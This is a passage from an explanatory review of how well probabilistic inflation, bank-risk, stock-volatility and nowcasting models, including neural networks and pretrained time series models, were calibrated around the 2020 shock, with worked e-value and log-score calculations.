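- an autoregression for monthly changes in inflation
- three Bayesian vector autoregressions (VARs), which predict each series from the recent values of all of them and differ in their prior assumptions
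- a dynamic factor model, which compresses the series into a few common factors
- a distributional random forest, which forecasts with a weighted set of past inflation outcomes that followed similar conditions

Grob and colleagues treat an e-value of about 100 as a clear rejection. These are some of their results for one month ahead, with the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (KS) on the full sample beside the highest e-value reached:

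| Model | US: KS | US: peak | Euro area: KS | Euro area: peak | Switzerland: KS | Switzerland: peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.26 | 18,200 | 0.52 | 200 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| No change (normal) | 0.16 | 1,870 | 0.66 | 1,210 | 0.20 | 2.1 |
| 20-month average | <0.001 | 10³⁴ | 0.15 | 10⁷ | 0.02 | 10⁹ |
| Bayesian VAR (Normal–Wishart prior) | 0.31 | 10³⁰ | 0.16 | 10²⁹ | 0.97 | 20,000 |
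| Factor model | 0.10 | 97,000 | 0.82 | 10⁷ | 0.06 | 1.4 |
| Random forest | <0.001 | 10¹⁴ | 0.004 | 113 | <0.001 | 10⁷ |

Including the other two Bayesian VARs, 24 combinations of model and economy have both a full-sample test result and e-values. The full-sample test rejects five of them at the 5% level. The e-values rise above 100 in those five and in 16 others.

The Bayesian VARs failed most clearly, because their bands were too narrow. In the United States, their e-values peaked during the financial crisis of 2008–09 at between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁶, depending on the prior and the horizon. In the euro area, they stayed low until the inflation surge of 2021–22, then reached as much as 10⁷⁹ for forecasts six months ahead. The Swiss failures were milder. E-values for forecasts one month ahead reached between 200 and 20,000 during the financial crisis, and there was no evidence against the VARs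 at three months ahead.

A few misses can produce numbers this large, because a U-shaped beta density grows without limit near 0 and 1. Even with the fixed Beta(0.5, 0.5) bet, a single outcome seven stated standard deviations above the mean multiplies the e-value by about 280,000. The size of an e-value therefore depends heavily on how extreme the worst misses were.

The factor model's one-month-ahead forecasts for the euro area are the best example of a failure that the full-sample test missed. The e-value stayed near 1 for most of the sample, began to climb in late 2022 and reached 19 million. The estimated PIT density for 2022 and 2023 was U-shaped, so the forecast bands had become too narrow. The full-sample p-value was still 0.82 because the forecasts were well calibrated before 2022 and roughly calibrated after 2023.

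The US factor model's bands were too wide in the 1990s, when the e-value rose to the order of 10,000. In the early 2000s the bands were too narrow, and the e-value fell because the bets were still based on the bands being too wide. This repeats the Schwerin pattern, with errors in the spread instead of the mean.

In the United States, the evidence against the 20-month average grew in calm years and dropped in 2008–09 and 2021–23. A band that hardly changes would produce this pattern, because it would be too wide in calm years and too narrow in crises.

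Grob and colleagues conclude that the simplest models were surprisingly well calibrated. These models did better than the Bayesian VARs, but both the autoregression and the normal no-change forecast fail the paper's own threshold one month ahead in the United States and the euro area. They pass at every horizon only in Switzerland.

### Failures that the e-values missed

At longer horizons the two methods often disagree in the other direction. For the US no-change forecast twelve months ahead, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value is 0.003, but the e-value never exceeds 40. Some of this disagreement arises because the betting method is weak at long horizons, but the p-values are also unreliable there because the forecasts overlap.

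A clearer failure occurred with the no-change forecast built from the last 20 monthly rates. If it were calibrated, the outcome would fall outside the range of those 20 rates about 10% of the time. In the euro area, this happened 46% of the time for forecasts one month ahead, yet the e-value never rose above 1.0.

Because the test skipped extreme PITs, it was much too favourable to the random forest in the euro area at horizons of three months or more. The forest can forecast only inflation rates that have occurred before, and 6% to 7% of euro-area outcomes fell outside its whole predictive distribution. Those outcomes have PITs of exactly 0 or 1, so the test skipped them, and the e-values show no evidence against the forest at those horizons. The test also skipped 9% to 10% of the Bayesian VARs' euro-area PITs at twelve months, but the VARs still failed decisively.

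### What the study implies for the 2020 warning

Grob and colleagues tested no neural network, and most of their models could not have issued a warning like the inflation network's. None of the nine has stochastic volatility. The widths of the normal forecasts depend mostly on average past errors, which change slowly. Only the random forest could widen its distribution sharply in response to a single month's predictors. The study is therefore good evidence that models without changing volatility become overconfident in a break, but little evidence about whether a warning is the right size.

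The inputs would also have weakened any warning. The roughly 20 predictors per economy cover money, credit, interest rates and prices but not output or employment, so they omit the collapse in activity that preceded the network's wide bands. Grob and colleagues also capped every predictor's extreme values at its 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles. This is a sensible way to keep forecasts stable, but the network's bands probably widened because its inputs were unprecedented.

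The paper does not single out a jump in the evidence in spring 2020. The COVID-19 shock it describes is mostly the inflation that followed in 2021–23. It also uses data as published in 2025, so the monitoring is sequential but not a real-time test.

### Bank risk forecasts

Bank regulators have a similar monitoring problem with daily data. They want to know quickly whether a bank understates its risk, and they care much less if it overstates it. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022), in *E-backtesting*, developed bets for this purpose. Their introductory example tests whether a stated variance *v* is too small, assuming that the forecast mean is right. The tester stakes a fraction *λ* of the current wealth on the squared error *e*²:

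$$\text{new wealth} = \text{old wealth} \times \left(1 - \lambda + \lambda\,\frac{e^2}{v}\right)$$

If the true variance is at most *v*, the ratio averages at most 1, so the bet can't make money on average. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution. With *λ* at 0.1, an error of ten stated standard deviations multiplies the wealth by 10.9, and two such errors multiply it by more than 100. Unlike the PIT method, this bet counts the most extreme misses in full.

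There is no such bet against a variance that is too large. A distribution can have a huge variance because of very rare, very large errors, so no run of small errors can rule out a large variance. Showing that a warning was exaggerated requires an assumption about the distribution's shape, for example that it is normal, as the forecaster stated.

The main application is expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which regulators now use at the 97.5% level in place of value-at-risk. The ratio becomes

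$$\frac{\text{loss above the value-at-risk}}{0.025 \times (\text{expected shortfall} - \text{value-at-risk})}$$

with zero in the numerator on days when the loss is smaller than the value-at-risk. Suppose a bank states a value-at-risk of 2% and an expected shortfall of 2.5%. On a day with a 6% loss, the ratio is 4/0.0125, or 320. With a stake of 1%, the evidence grows 4.2-fold that day and shrinks by 1% on every ordinary day. According to *On E-Backtesting* (2026), earlier tests of expected shortfall often relied on restrictive assumptions, required a fixed sample size or had only approximately correct error rates.

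In *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, Wang and Yu (2026) removed the need for a value-at-risk forecast by requiring the evidence to hold for every plausible value-at-risk. They tested forecasts for the NASDAQ share index from 2005 to 2021. The forecasts came from GARCH models with different assumptions about the tails, refitted daily to the last 500 losses.

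For forecasts with normal tails, all four versions of the test reached an e-value of 10 by late 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis. The only new detection in 2020 came in mid-March, when forecasts that took their tails from the last 500 days reached 5 under one rule for choosing the stake. They never reached 10 under that rule. This is weak evidence, because a correct forecaster has up to a 20% chance of reaching 5. Most of the other forecasts had already failed by then, so their detection dates can't show whether March 2020 added to the evidence against them.

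When forecasts used a lopsided, fat-tailed distribution and their expected shortfall was raised by 10%, the test statistic never reached 5 in any version of the test, through both 2008 and March 2020. A reactive model with new data every day and a modest safety margin therefore gave little sign of understating risk. However, these tests have trouble detecting small understatements, even with 500 observations, which would take 125 years to collect for quarterly inflation. In simulations over 500 days, Wang and Yu's method reached 5 for a 10% understatement in 42% to 44% of cases when shocks were normal, but only 9% to 12% when they had fat tails.

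### Two forecasters betting against each other

A rival forecaster's predictive distribution can also serve as a bet. If *g* is the density under test and *f* is the rival's, then the ratio *f*(*y*)/*g*(*y*) at the outcome *y* has an expected value of at most 1 when *g* is correct. The logarithm of the product of these ratios over successive outcomes is the difference between the two forecasters' total log scores.

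Suppose two forecasters state normal distributions for inflation, one with a standard deviation of 12 points and the other with a standard deviation of 1, and inflation misses both means by 10 points. The wide forecast's density at the outcome is about 3 × 10²⁰ times the narrow one's, so the betting test overwhelmingly rejects the narrow forecast after a single quarter. It can do so because it assumes the narrow forecast's distribution is correct, and under that distribution the outcome was practically impossible. The Diebold–Mariano test would find nothing significant, because the same quarter also increases its standard error.

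Rejecting one forecaster doesn't prove that the other is right, or even better on average. Arnold and colleagues point to two methods from 2021 that test directly whether one forecaster is better, one by Henzi and Ziegel and the other by Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas. Both compare the scores of two sets of probabilities for a yes-or-no event as the outcomes arrive. An economist could use them for an event such as falling prices next quarter. The results would depend on sharpness as well as calibration.

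The same ratio can test whether a warning is exaggerated. An economist could bet only in quarters when the network's forecast has an unusually large standard deviation, each time backing a normal distribution with the same mean and a third of that standard deviation. The bet is fair if the network's PITs are uniform given everything known beforehand, including the warning. If the network overstates its uncertainty threefold, the evidence typically grows 1.9-fold per warned quarter and passes 20 after about five of them. This bet can at most triple the evidence in one quarter, so it could not reach 20 in two warned quarters, however small the errors were. A bet on a tenfold exaggeration could reach 20 in two, but the economist would have to choose it before seeing the outcomes.

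## How did neural forecasts and their rivals perform from 2020 onwards?

The redesigned HNN has a much longer record than the two quarters of 2020 for which its predecessor gave a warning. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested it on US quarterly data from 2007 to 2022, forecasting output growth, unemployment, inflation, housing starts and share prices one and four quarters ahead. Their slides from November 2023 give the results, and *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* repeats the log scores in 2026, crediting them to the journal version. The test covers eight models:

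| Model | Where the width of its bands comes from |
|---|---|
| HNN | A variance hemisphere that uses all the inputs |
| Two plain neural networks | GARCH or stochastic volatility, fitted to errors on held-out quarters |
| DeepAR, from Amazon | A network with LSTM layers that outputs a normal distribution |
| Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) | Stochastic volatility around the sum of 250 small decision trees |
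| Bayesian linear regression | Stochastic volatility |
| Two autoregressions | GARCH or stochastic volatility |

This is a pseudo-out-of-sample test on a single dataset that ends in 2022. The neural networks were retrained every two years and the other models every quarter. If the two-year cycle began in 2007, the 2020 forecasts came from networks trained on data to the end of 2018, and the 2021 and 2022 forecasts came from networks trained on data that included 2020.

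### Calibration before the pandemic

The slides report calibration only up to 2019 for all eight models. Across the 80 combinations of eight models, five targets and two horizons, coverage of the 68% intervals ranged from 40% to 92%. It was above 68% in 54 combinations, so the intervals were more often too wide than too narrow. A slide heading names DeepAR and BART as the troublesome models.

The PIT test rejected only 7 of the 80 combinations at the 5% level. Perfect forecasts would have produced about 4, so with 52 quarters of data the test barely distinguished this mixed group from a perfect one.

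### Five hits in twelve quarters

Calibration figures that extend to 2022 exist only for inflation one quarter ahead, and only for HNN and for the version built on the neural Phillips curve. Both versions look fine:

| Network | Coverage to 2019 | Coverage to 2022 | PIT p-value to 2019 | PIT p-value to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HNN | 67.3% | 62.5% | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Phillips curve version | 69.2% | 64.1% | 0.74 | 0.69 |

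HNN's 68% intervals contained the outcome in only 5 of the twelve quarters from 2020 to 2022, or 42%. The slides don't give this figure separately, so we calculated it from the coverage rates they do give. Coverage of 67.3% over the 52 quarters through 2019 is 35 quarters, and 62.5% over the 64 quarters through 2022 is 40. The Phillips curve version's total rose from 36 to 41, so its intervals also contained the outcome in 5 of the twelve quarters.

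If the quarters are independent and the intervals correct, the chance of 5 or fewer hits is about 5%. This suggests overconfidence but does not prove it. The 95% confidence interval for the true coverage is wide, from about 15% to 72%, and misses in neighbouring quarters of the same inflation surge are unlikely to be independent. The two networks are also too similar to count as separate tests.

HNN's PIT p-value rose even though the badly covered quarters were added to the sample, because there were too few of them to affect the test much. Correct intervals would miss about 4 of the 12 outcomes, and HNN's missed 7. Three extra misses among 64 outcomes change the share of PITs below any level by at most about 0.05, but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects only if the gap reaches 0.17.

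### Scores for the new quarters

The same subtraction works for log scores, which the slides give for every model. If the average score is *L*₁₉ over the 52 quarters to 2019 and *L*₂₂ over all 64, then the average over the last twelve is

$$\frac{64\,L_{22} - 52\,L_{19}}{12}$$

HNN's inflation score averaged −3.63 through 2019 and −3.41 through 2022 (lower is better), which implies an average of −2.46 for 2020–22. The table repeats this calculation for all one-quarter forecasts of four targets. The output growth scores exclude 2020, so they add only eight new quarters. Rounding in the published averages makes each implied figure uncertain by about 0.05, or 0.07 for output growth.

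| Model | Inflation, 2020–22 | Share prices, 2020–22 | Housing starts, 2020–22 | Output growth, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HNN | −2.46 | −1.39 | −0.77 | −3.48 |
| Autoregression | −3.58 | −1.56 | −1.15 | −3.30 |
| DeepAR | −3.30 | −0.22 | −0.57 | −3.56 |
| BART | 5.68 | −1.60 | 0.67 | −2.61 |
| Bayesian linear regression | −2.16 | −1.46 | 0.12 | −3.24 |
| Plain network, GARCH | −1.95 | −1.54 | −0.28 | −2.53 |
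| Plain network, stochastic volatility | 1.70 | −1.56 | −0.49 | −2.92 |

A simple autoregression with changing volatility beat HNN on all three targets that include 2020, but lost to it on output growth, the one target here without 2020. The comparison slightly favours the autoregression, because the authors show only the better of its two versions. HNN had the best score for share prices over the whole period from 2007 to 2022 because of its results before the pandemic, but it came sixth out of seven in the twelve new quarters.

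Only the inflation gap is large, totalling about 13 points of log score over the twelve quarters, compared with about 2 for share prices and 5 for housing. A single outcome five stated standard deviations from the forecast could account for most of that gap, and averages can't show whether that happened.

The autoregression's score improved from −3.26 to −3.58, so HNN's worse score doesn't mean that inflation had become harder to forecast. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* explains that an autoregression trained on data going back to the 1970s predicts that inflation will persist, which suited the surge of 2021–22. HNN's worse score therefore came from its own forecast errors and the width of its bands.

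Much of the poor performance probably dates from 2020 itself. In the same paper's separate test of point forecasts after the pandemic, only the Phillips curve network had a smaller average squared error for inflation than the autoregression. That test leaves out 2020 and doesn't evaluate uncertainty.

Over the full period, too, DeepAR scored better than HNN for inflation one quarter ahead, at −3.52 against −3.41. The Phillips curve version scored better than both, at −3.60, although its implied score for 2020–22 is worse, at −2.43.

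Some evidence from Europe favours HNN. For forecasts of euro-area industrial production six months ahead, HNN's implied score for 2020–22 is −3.88, against −3.30 for the autoregression, and the slide has no note that 2020 was left out. For euro-area share prices, however, HNN again did worse, at 0.29 against −0.28.

### Why HNN still looks best on average

In the abstract of the journal version, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues credit HNN with "enviable reliability". *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* supports this with results averaged over all targets, horizons and periods. HNN's log score was 17% better than an autoregression with stochastic volatility. Against the same benchmark, Bayesian linear regression was 3% better, BART 48% worse and DeepAR 100% worse.

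That average is little guide to the pandemic because it combines results for 2007–19 with results for 2007–22, so the earlier quarters count twice and the quarters after 2019 get less than a tenth of the weight. Percentages of a log score are also hard to interpret, since they depend on the units. Measuring inflation in percentage points instead of fractions adds 4.6 to every model's score, which changes the percentages but not the differences between models.

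The average reflects a real strength of HNN, which avoided the worst failures. DeepAR did well for output growth one quarter ahead, but its score for growth four quarters ahead worsened from −2.83 to 1.27 when 2021 and 2022 were added to the sample. That implies an average score of about 28 for the eight new quarters, which corresponds to errors around eight times the standard deviation DeepAR stated. HNN's implied average for the same forecasts is about −3.

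### Too wide or too narrow?

A bad log score can come from bands that are too wide or too narrow. The slides' R² for absolute errors helps show which, assuming it compares each absolute error directly with the predicted standard deviation. If errors are normal with constant variance, setting every predicted standard deviation to zero gives an R² of −1.75. Narrow bands alone can't push R² much lower, so a far more negative value means that some bands were much too wide.

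For output growth one quarter ahead, BART's R² was 0.07 up to 2019 and −22.2 up to 2022, even with 2020 excluded from the score. If error sizes varied about as much as before, its predicted standard deviations in 2021 and 2022 were too large by roughly eight times a typical error. The R² of the plain network with GARCH fell from 0.21 to −3.82. Both models have reactive volatility. They still used the data from 2020, and their bands apparently stayed too wide after the economy had calmed down.

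BART had the opposite problem on inflation, where its bands were too narrow. Its implied log score for 2020–22 is 5.68, and its R² was only −0.41, so its bands can't have been hugely too wide. A score that bad requires errors of more than four stated standard deviations on average.

Predicted volatility tracked the size of inflation errors somewhat better when the sample included 2020–22. HNN's R² rose from −0.06 to 0.17, and the Phillips curve version's rose from 0.09 to 0.13. Together with the low coverage, these results suggest that the bands widened at about the right times, but not by enough.

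The original network's bands for late 2020 were more than 20 points wide and possibly far wider. The redesigned Phillips curve network's predicted uncertainty can't have been wildly exaggerated that year, unless some errors were themselves enormous. If the typical error is 1 point, a single quarter with a predicted standard deviation 10 points larger than the error would lower R² by about 4, which is incompatible with the network's R² of 0.13. Any of the design changes, such as the switch from the exponential to softplus, could explain why the two networks' predicted uncertainty differed so much.

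HNN did worse on other targets. For unemployment four quarters ahead, its R² fell from 0.49 to −1.23, with 2020 again excluded. The negative value could come from bands that were too wide or too narrow.

### How statistical models adapted

Conventional models also had trouble with 2020. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, note that even Bayesian vector autoregressions (VARs) with stochastic volatility struggled to track the fall in output and employment. Economists tried several repairs, which widen the bands at different times:

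| Method | Forecast made before the first shock | Forecasts made soon after it |
|---|---|---|
| GARCH or stochastic volatility | Usual width | Wide, narrowing slowly |
| Stochastic volatility with outlier terms | Slightly wider than usual, as in every period | Close to the usual width |
| Scaling up the pandemic months | Usual width | Wide, narrowing at an estimated rate |
| Leaving the pandemic out of estimation | Usual width | Usual width |
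| Quantile regression on financial conditions | Wide if markets are already under stress | Narrower as markets recover |

Forecast bands from a GARCH model can stay wide for too long after a shock. Suppose the next variance is 0.05, plus 0.10 times the last squared error, plus 0.85 times the last variance. The standard deviation is 1 in calm times and jumps to 3.3 after an error of 10 points. Even if all later errors are only 1 point, it is still 2.5 four quarters later.

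The economists Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark, Massimiliano Marcellino and Elmar Mertens dealt with this by splitting volatility into a lasting part and a temporary part. In their model, each shock's standard deviation is multiplied by an extra factor that usually equals 1 but is occasionally much larger for a single period. The model can then treat April 2020 as a one-off event instead of the start of a long volatile period. They found its density forecasts were much less sensitive to the pandemic data and fitted that period better than those of a standard VAR. They compared the models using scores based on predictive densities, which doesn't establish that the bands were calibrated.

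The outlier factor also changes forecasts made in ordinary times. Suppose it multiplies a standard deviation of 1 by 10 once every 40 quarters on average. The 95% band is then only 11% wider than without outliers, but the log score for a 10-point error falls from 50.9 to 7.4, because the model always assigns some probability to outliers of that size. A model like this can beat its rivals in 2020 without warning that 2020 would be different. Goulet Coulombe similarly complains that stochastic volatility can adjust for outliers only after they occur.

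Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri, whose wider bands for 2020 Ho reproduced, took a more direct route. They multiplied the standard deviation of every shock by one estimated factor for March 2020, another for April and a third for May, and then let the factor decay:

$$s_{\text{May}+j} = 1 + (s_{\text{May}} - 1)\,\rho^{\,j}$$

If the factor is 10 in May and *ρ* is 0.8, it is still 3.4 after six months and 1.6 after a year. If *ρ* is 0.5, it falls to 1.1 after six months. The economists had to estimate *ρ* from a single pandemic, and they supplied the date of the break themselves. The method can therefore correct a model after everyone has noticed a shock, but it cannot warn of a shock in advance.

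Others left the pandemic months out of the estimation. Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song did this because those months changed their model's forecasts substantially. Lenza and Primiceri accept the omission for estimating a model's coefficients but object to it for forecasting, because a model estimated without the pandemic months will greatly understate the uncertainty that follows.

All these repairs date from after March 2020, so none of them has a real-time record for the first shock.

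Ordinary decision trees, like Grob and colleagues' random forest, can't predict a value outside the range they have seen. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović found that methods able to go beyond that range became very competitive for the UK during the pandemic. Some of them correctly predicted unprecedented values for hours worked and avoided predicting collapses in employment and house prices that never came. This was a pseudo-out-of-sample comparison of point forecasts, so it shows that extrapolating can help but not whether the methods could indicate when it was risky. The same paper cites a US study in which VARs built from Bayesian trees often beat large VARs with stochastic volatility, but by limited margins.

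Quantile regression on financial conditions is the only method in the table that could have widened its bands before the first shock. It estimates a quantile of output growth, such as the 5% quantile, directly from an index of financial stress, so the lower edge of the band drops when financial conditions tighten. Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone popularized this approach in 2019. But in 2020, financial stress surged only weeks before output collapsed. A first-quarter average of financial conditions mixes those weeks with two calm months, so it would have given at most a weak warning.

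The approach also had critics for reasons unrelated to the pandemic. Mikkel Plagborg-Møller and colleagues tested it in 2020 on 13 advanced economies, partly in real time. They concluded that no predictor they tried gave robust and precise advance warning of tail risks, and that financial variables added little information beyond output data. If so, it would also be hard to train HNN to give such warnings using a few decades of quarterly data.

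### Neural volatility forecasts for stock markets

Daily share prices supply far more data than quarterly statistics, and nobody revises them later. *Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test a small neural network inside a conventional volatility model. It forecasts eight stock indices one day ahead from January 2020 to May 2026 and reports the first half of 2020 separately.

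Their model updates the log of the variance after each day's return:

$$\log\sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + \frac{\alpha}{2}\big(z_t\,\phi(z_t) - 1\big) + \beta\log\sigma^2_t$$

Here *z* is the return divided by its stated standard deviation, and *φ* measures how steeply the logarithm of the assumed density falls at *z*. The assumed distribution therefore determines how strongly the model reacts to a surprise. The table shows the reaction to one day's return, starting from average volatility and using the parameters that Zhao and colleagues estimated for the UK's FTSE index up to 2019.

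| Size of return, in stated standard deviations | Next day's standard deviation, normal | Next day's standard deviation, Student's *t* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times as large | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 2.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 30 times | 1.6 times |

The two models react alike to moderate surprises. After an extreme one, the normal model raises its estimate of uncertainty nineteen times as much as the *t* model, and the data before 2020 contain very few days that could show which is right. Zhao and colleagues trained a network with 97 parameters to learn *φ*. For very large returns, the learned reaction grows roughly linearly. This is slower than under the normal distribution, but there is no ceiling as there is under the *t* distribution.

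In the first half of 2020, one version of the neural model had the best log score in all eight markets, but its margins over the *t* model were small. For the S&P 500, the average scores (lower is better) were 2.126 for the neural model, 2.139 for the *t* model and 2.218 for the normal model. Over about 125 trading days, that adds up to a lead of about 1.6 points over the *t* model and more than 11 over the normal model. Most of the improvement over the normal model therefore came from allowing for fat tails, which can be done without a neural network.

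Which version did best also depended on the score. Zhao and colleagues tested four versions, varying how they trained the network and for how long. During the same months, a different version had the best score for tail risk in all eight markets, but their statistical comparison of log scores over the full period rejected that version in every market. Someone choosing a model in January 2020 couldn't have known which version to pick.

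The researchers chose the network's size using data up to 2019, and each forecast used only earlier returns. That comes close to a real-time test, although they designed the method years after the crash. They compared out-of-sample forecasts only by scores, without testing coverage or PITs. To check whether the distribution had the right shape, they used the FTSE data on which they had trained the models. The results therefore don't show whether the models forecast the right level of risk in March 2020. All the models are also reactive, because they update using only past returns.

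Herrig found that neural forecasts of stock market risk responded less than GARCH to changes in volatility, and two of the three networks responded very little. Kılıç compared forecasts of realised volatility for accuracy, not calibration, and found that machine-learning models sometimes beat a standard regression on past volatility but didn't systematically beat the wider set of econometric models. That result held for different training samples, larger sets of predictors and individual shares.

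### Nowcasts for Singapore

A nowcast estimates the current quarter's growth before the official figure comes out. Nowcasts can use data from the quarter itself, so they should lose less accuracy than forecasts in a sudden shock. In *Opening the Black Box*, Attolico (2025) nowcast Singapore's GDP growth from the first quarter of 2017 to the second quarter of 2023, using about 70 variables. The models included two neural networks, one with recurrent layers. Attolico gave each nowcast a 95% interval by repeatedly resampling blocks of past data.

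The neural networks and the penalised linear models typically had errors 40% to 60% smaller than those of a no-change forecast, an autoregression and a factor model. Attolico restandardised the data at each step to exclude later information, but reconstructed the nowcasts afterwards, so the test is pseudo-out-of-sample.

Attolico's formal tests compare the accuracy of the nowcasts and check whether the errors of combined models are normally distributed and whether they are correlated over time. None of these tests measures whether the intervals contained 95% of the outcomes. One could count the misses, meaning outcomes outside the intervals, but 26 quarters are too few for a strong test. Rejecting the intervals as too narrow would require four misses, so a network that failed only in the three worst quarters of 2020 would pass.

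## Are large pretrained forecasting models calibrated, and can they be tested on 2020?

A neural network trained on US quarterly data has only a handful of recessions to learn from. Developers pretrain time series foundation models on a huge collection of series from many fields, such as electricity use, traffic and retail sales. Users then apply them to new series without retraining, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. Many of the training series contain sudden breaks, so these models have far more examples from which to learn how uncertain the future is after one. But the training data may also include 2020, which makes it hard to tell whether a model can forecast such a shock or has memorized the outcome.

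### How the models state their uncertainty

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts the models by what they output, which also determines how much they reveal about extreme outcomes:

| Output | Examples | Information about extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a density, such as Student's *t* or a mixture | Lag-Llama, Moirai 1.1 | The assumed shape sets the tails |
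| Probabilities for a fixed set of bins | Chronos-T5, TabPFN-TS | Usually none beyond the outermost bins |
| Selected quantiles | Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM | None beyond the outermost quantiles |
| Sampled future paths | Sundial | With 100 paths, about one lies below the 1% quantile |

Many recent models output quantiles, often only the nine from 10% to 90%. For the illustrative inflation forecast with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 point, the outermost quantiles are 0.7% and 3.3%. If prices then fall at a rate of 1.8%, we learn only that the outcome was in the lowest tenth of the forecast, as it would have been with inflation of 0.6%. The PIT could be anything from 0 to 0.1, and we can't compute a log score without assuming a shape for the tail. Such a model can still warn of unusual uncertainty by moving its outer quantiles further apart, but it gives no probability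 for an outcome as extreme as those of 2020.

These models also usually rescale each series by its own recent mean and standard deviation, which limits how extreme an input can be. In a window of 120 months, no value can be more than about 11 standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme value also raises the standard deviation. The inflation network's 2020 inputs had no such limit.

Rescaling can also widen the bands automatically after a shock, even if the network has learned nothing about crises. Suppose a 120-month window contains 119 months with a standard deviation of 1 point and one month that is 20 points above their mean. The standard deviation of the whole window is about 2.1, so the same network output becomes a band about twice as wide in the original units. Unless the network learns to compensate, the band stays that wide until the extreme month leaves the window ten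 years later.

### Comparison with older methods

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five pretrained models that output quantiles. They measured calibration by counting how often outcomes fell at or below each predicted quantile:

$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{q=0.1}^{0.9}\big|\,\text{share of outcomes at or below the } q\text{-quantile} - q\,\big|$$

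For example, if 13% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, that quantile contributes an error of 3 percentage points. The datasets covered online reviews, shop sales, blood glucose, heart rates, crime reports and patent filings. On the first five, the pretrained models had errors of 1 to 8 points. ARIMA, a standard statistical model that forecasts a series from its own past, had errors of 13 to 20 points. N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately on each dataset, had errors of 6 to 12 points.

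The pretrained models were not systematically overconfident on these five datasets. Averaged over four interval levels, their coverage was within about 6 percentage points of the stated level in every case but one. On the patent data, however, all the models were overconfident, and the pretrained ones had errors of 15 to 26 points. Patents were the only monthly series and were forecast 64 months ahead, which makes them a hard case but also the closest to macroeconomic data.

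The pretrained models' low errors are informative, but their lead over ARIMA isn't, because the ARIMA baseline appears to be flawed. Adler and colleagues also tested the models on pure random noise, where a correctly fitted ARIMA model should be almost perfect, and ARIMA's intervals were twice as wide as they should have been. Even 64 observations are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 9%, so the problem was probably in how the software produced the intervals.

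Adler and colleagues also replaced the models' output layers. Quantiles, Student's *t* and a mixture of distributions did about equally well, while a normal distribution gave intervals that were consistently too wide. Fat tails could explain this. If errors follow Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom and a model forecasts a normal distribution with the correct variance, its 80% intervals contain 89% of outcomes, yet errors beyond four standard deviations are about a hundred times as common as forecast. This model would look too cautious on a test that uses only the 10% to 90% quantiles.

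The paper leaves abrupt changes in the data for future work, although some of its test data come from the pandemic. On the review data, which run from February 2020 to June 2021, the pretrained models' errors were only 1.2 to 1.5 points. But the models forecast at most 64 hours ahead from the previous three weeks of data, so they could adapt quickly. Any failures in the first days of the lockdowns would not be visible in an average over 360,000 forecasts.

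### Errors that pooling hides

The 2026 study tested 14 pretrained models on 55 datasets, again using the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%. It calculated the calibration error in three ways:

1. Pool all forecasts, as Adler and colleagues did.
2. Calculate the error separately for each step ahead, then average the results.
3. At each step, also compare forecasts that gave similar values for the same quantile. For example, among all forecasts with a 90% quantile near 5, about 90% of outcomes should fall below it.

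Each measure removes a way for errors to cancel, so the result can only rise or stay the same. These are the errors in percentage points for some of the models:

| Model | Pooled | By step | By step and predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
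| Chronos-T5 | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

The error by step was on average 40% larger than the pooled error. In one extreme case, Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds had a pooled error of only 0.8 points because coverage errors of up to 38 points at particular hours of the day cancelled over the 48-hour forecast.

Part of the 40% is sampling noise. Even a perfect forecaster with 100 independent forecasts at each step would have an average error by step of about 3.4 points, because chance errors no longer cancel when the steps are measured separately. The study therefore tested the differences and found that 82% were statistically significant at the 5% level. Noise also inflates the third measure, and explains about half of its increase for several models.

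The two papers' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both tested TiRex and the same version of Chronos-Bolt. Averaged over Adler and colleagues' six datasets, these models had pooled errors of 5.6 and 5.8 points, close to the 5.0 and 5.1 in the later study. The later study's conclusions are more pessimistic because it uses stricter measures and includes other types of model. The worst results came from Sundial and Chronos-T5, which generate samples instead of predicting quantiles directly. Sundial's 80% intervals contained 40% of outcomes. If the errors were normal and centred on the forecast, its stated standard deviation was about 41% of the true one.

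For four models, the study also checked more extreme quantiles. About one outcome in six fell below Sundial's 1% quantile, where only one in a hundred should. Chronos-2's average error at that level was 1 percentage point, which is much smaller than its 5.8 points at the 10% level but as large as the 1% probability itself. An event to which Chronos-2 assigns a 1% chance could easily happen 2% of the time, though some of this error is sampling noise.

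None of these measures tests warnings directly, because grouping forecasts by a predicted quantile mixes forecasts that have a high central value with forecasts that have a wide band. The researchers could instead group their existing forecasts by relative width, which the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's records would also allow. One of the researchers' 55 datasets consists of COVID-19 deaths, but they don't discuss its results separately.

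### What recalibration reveals about drift

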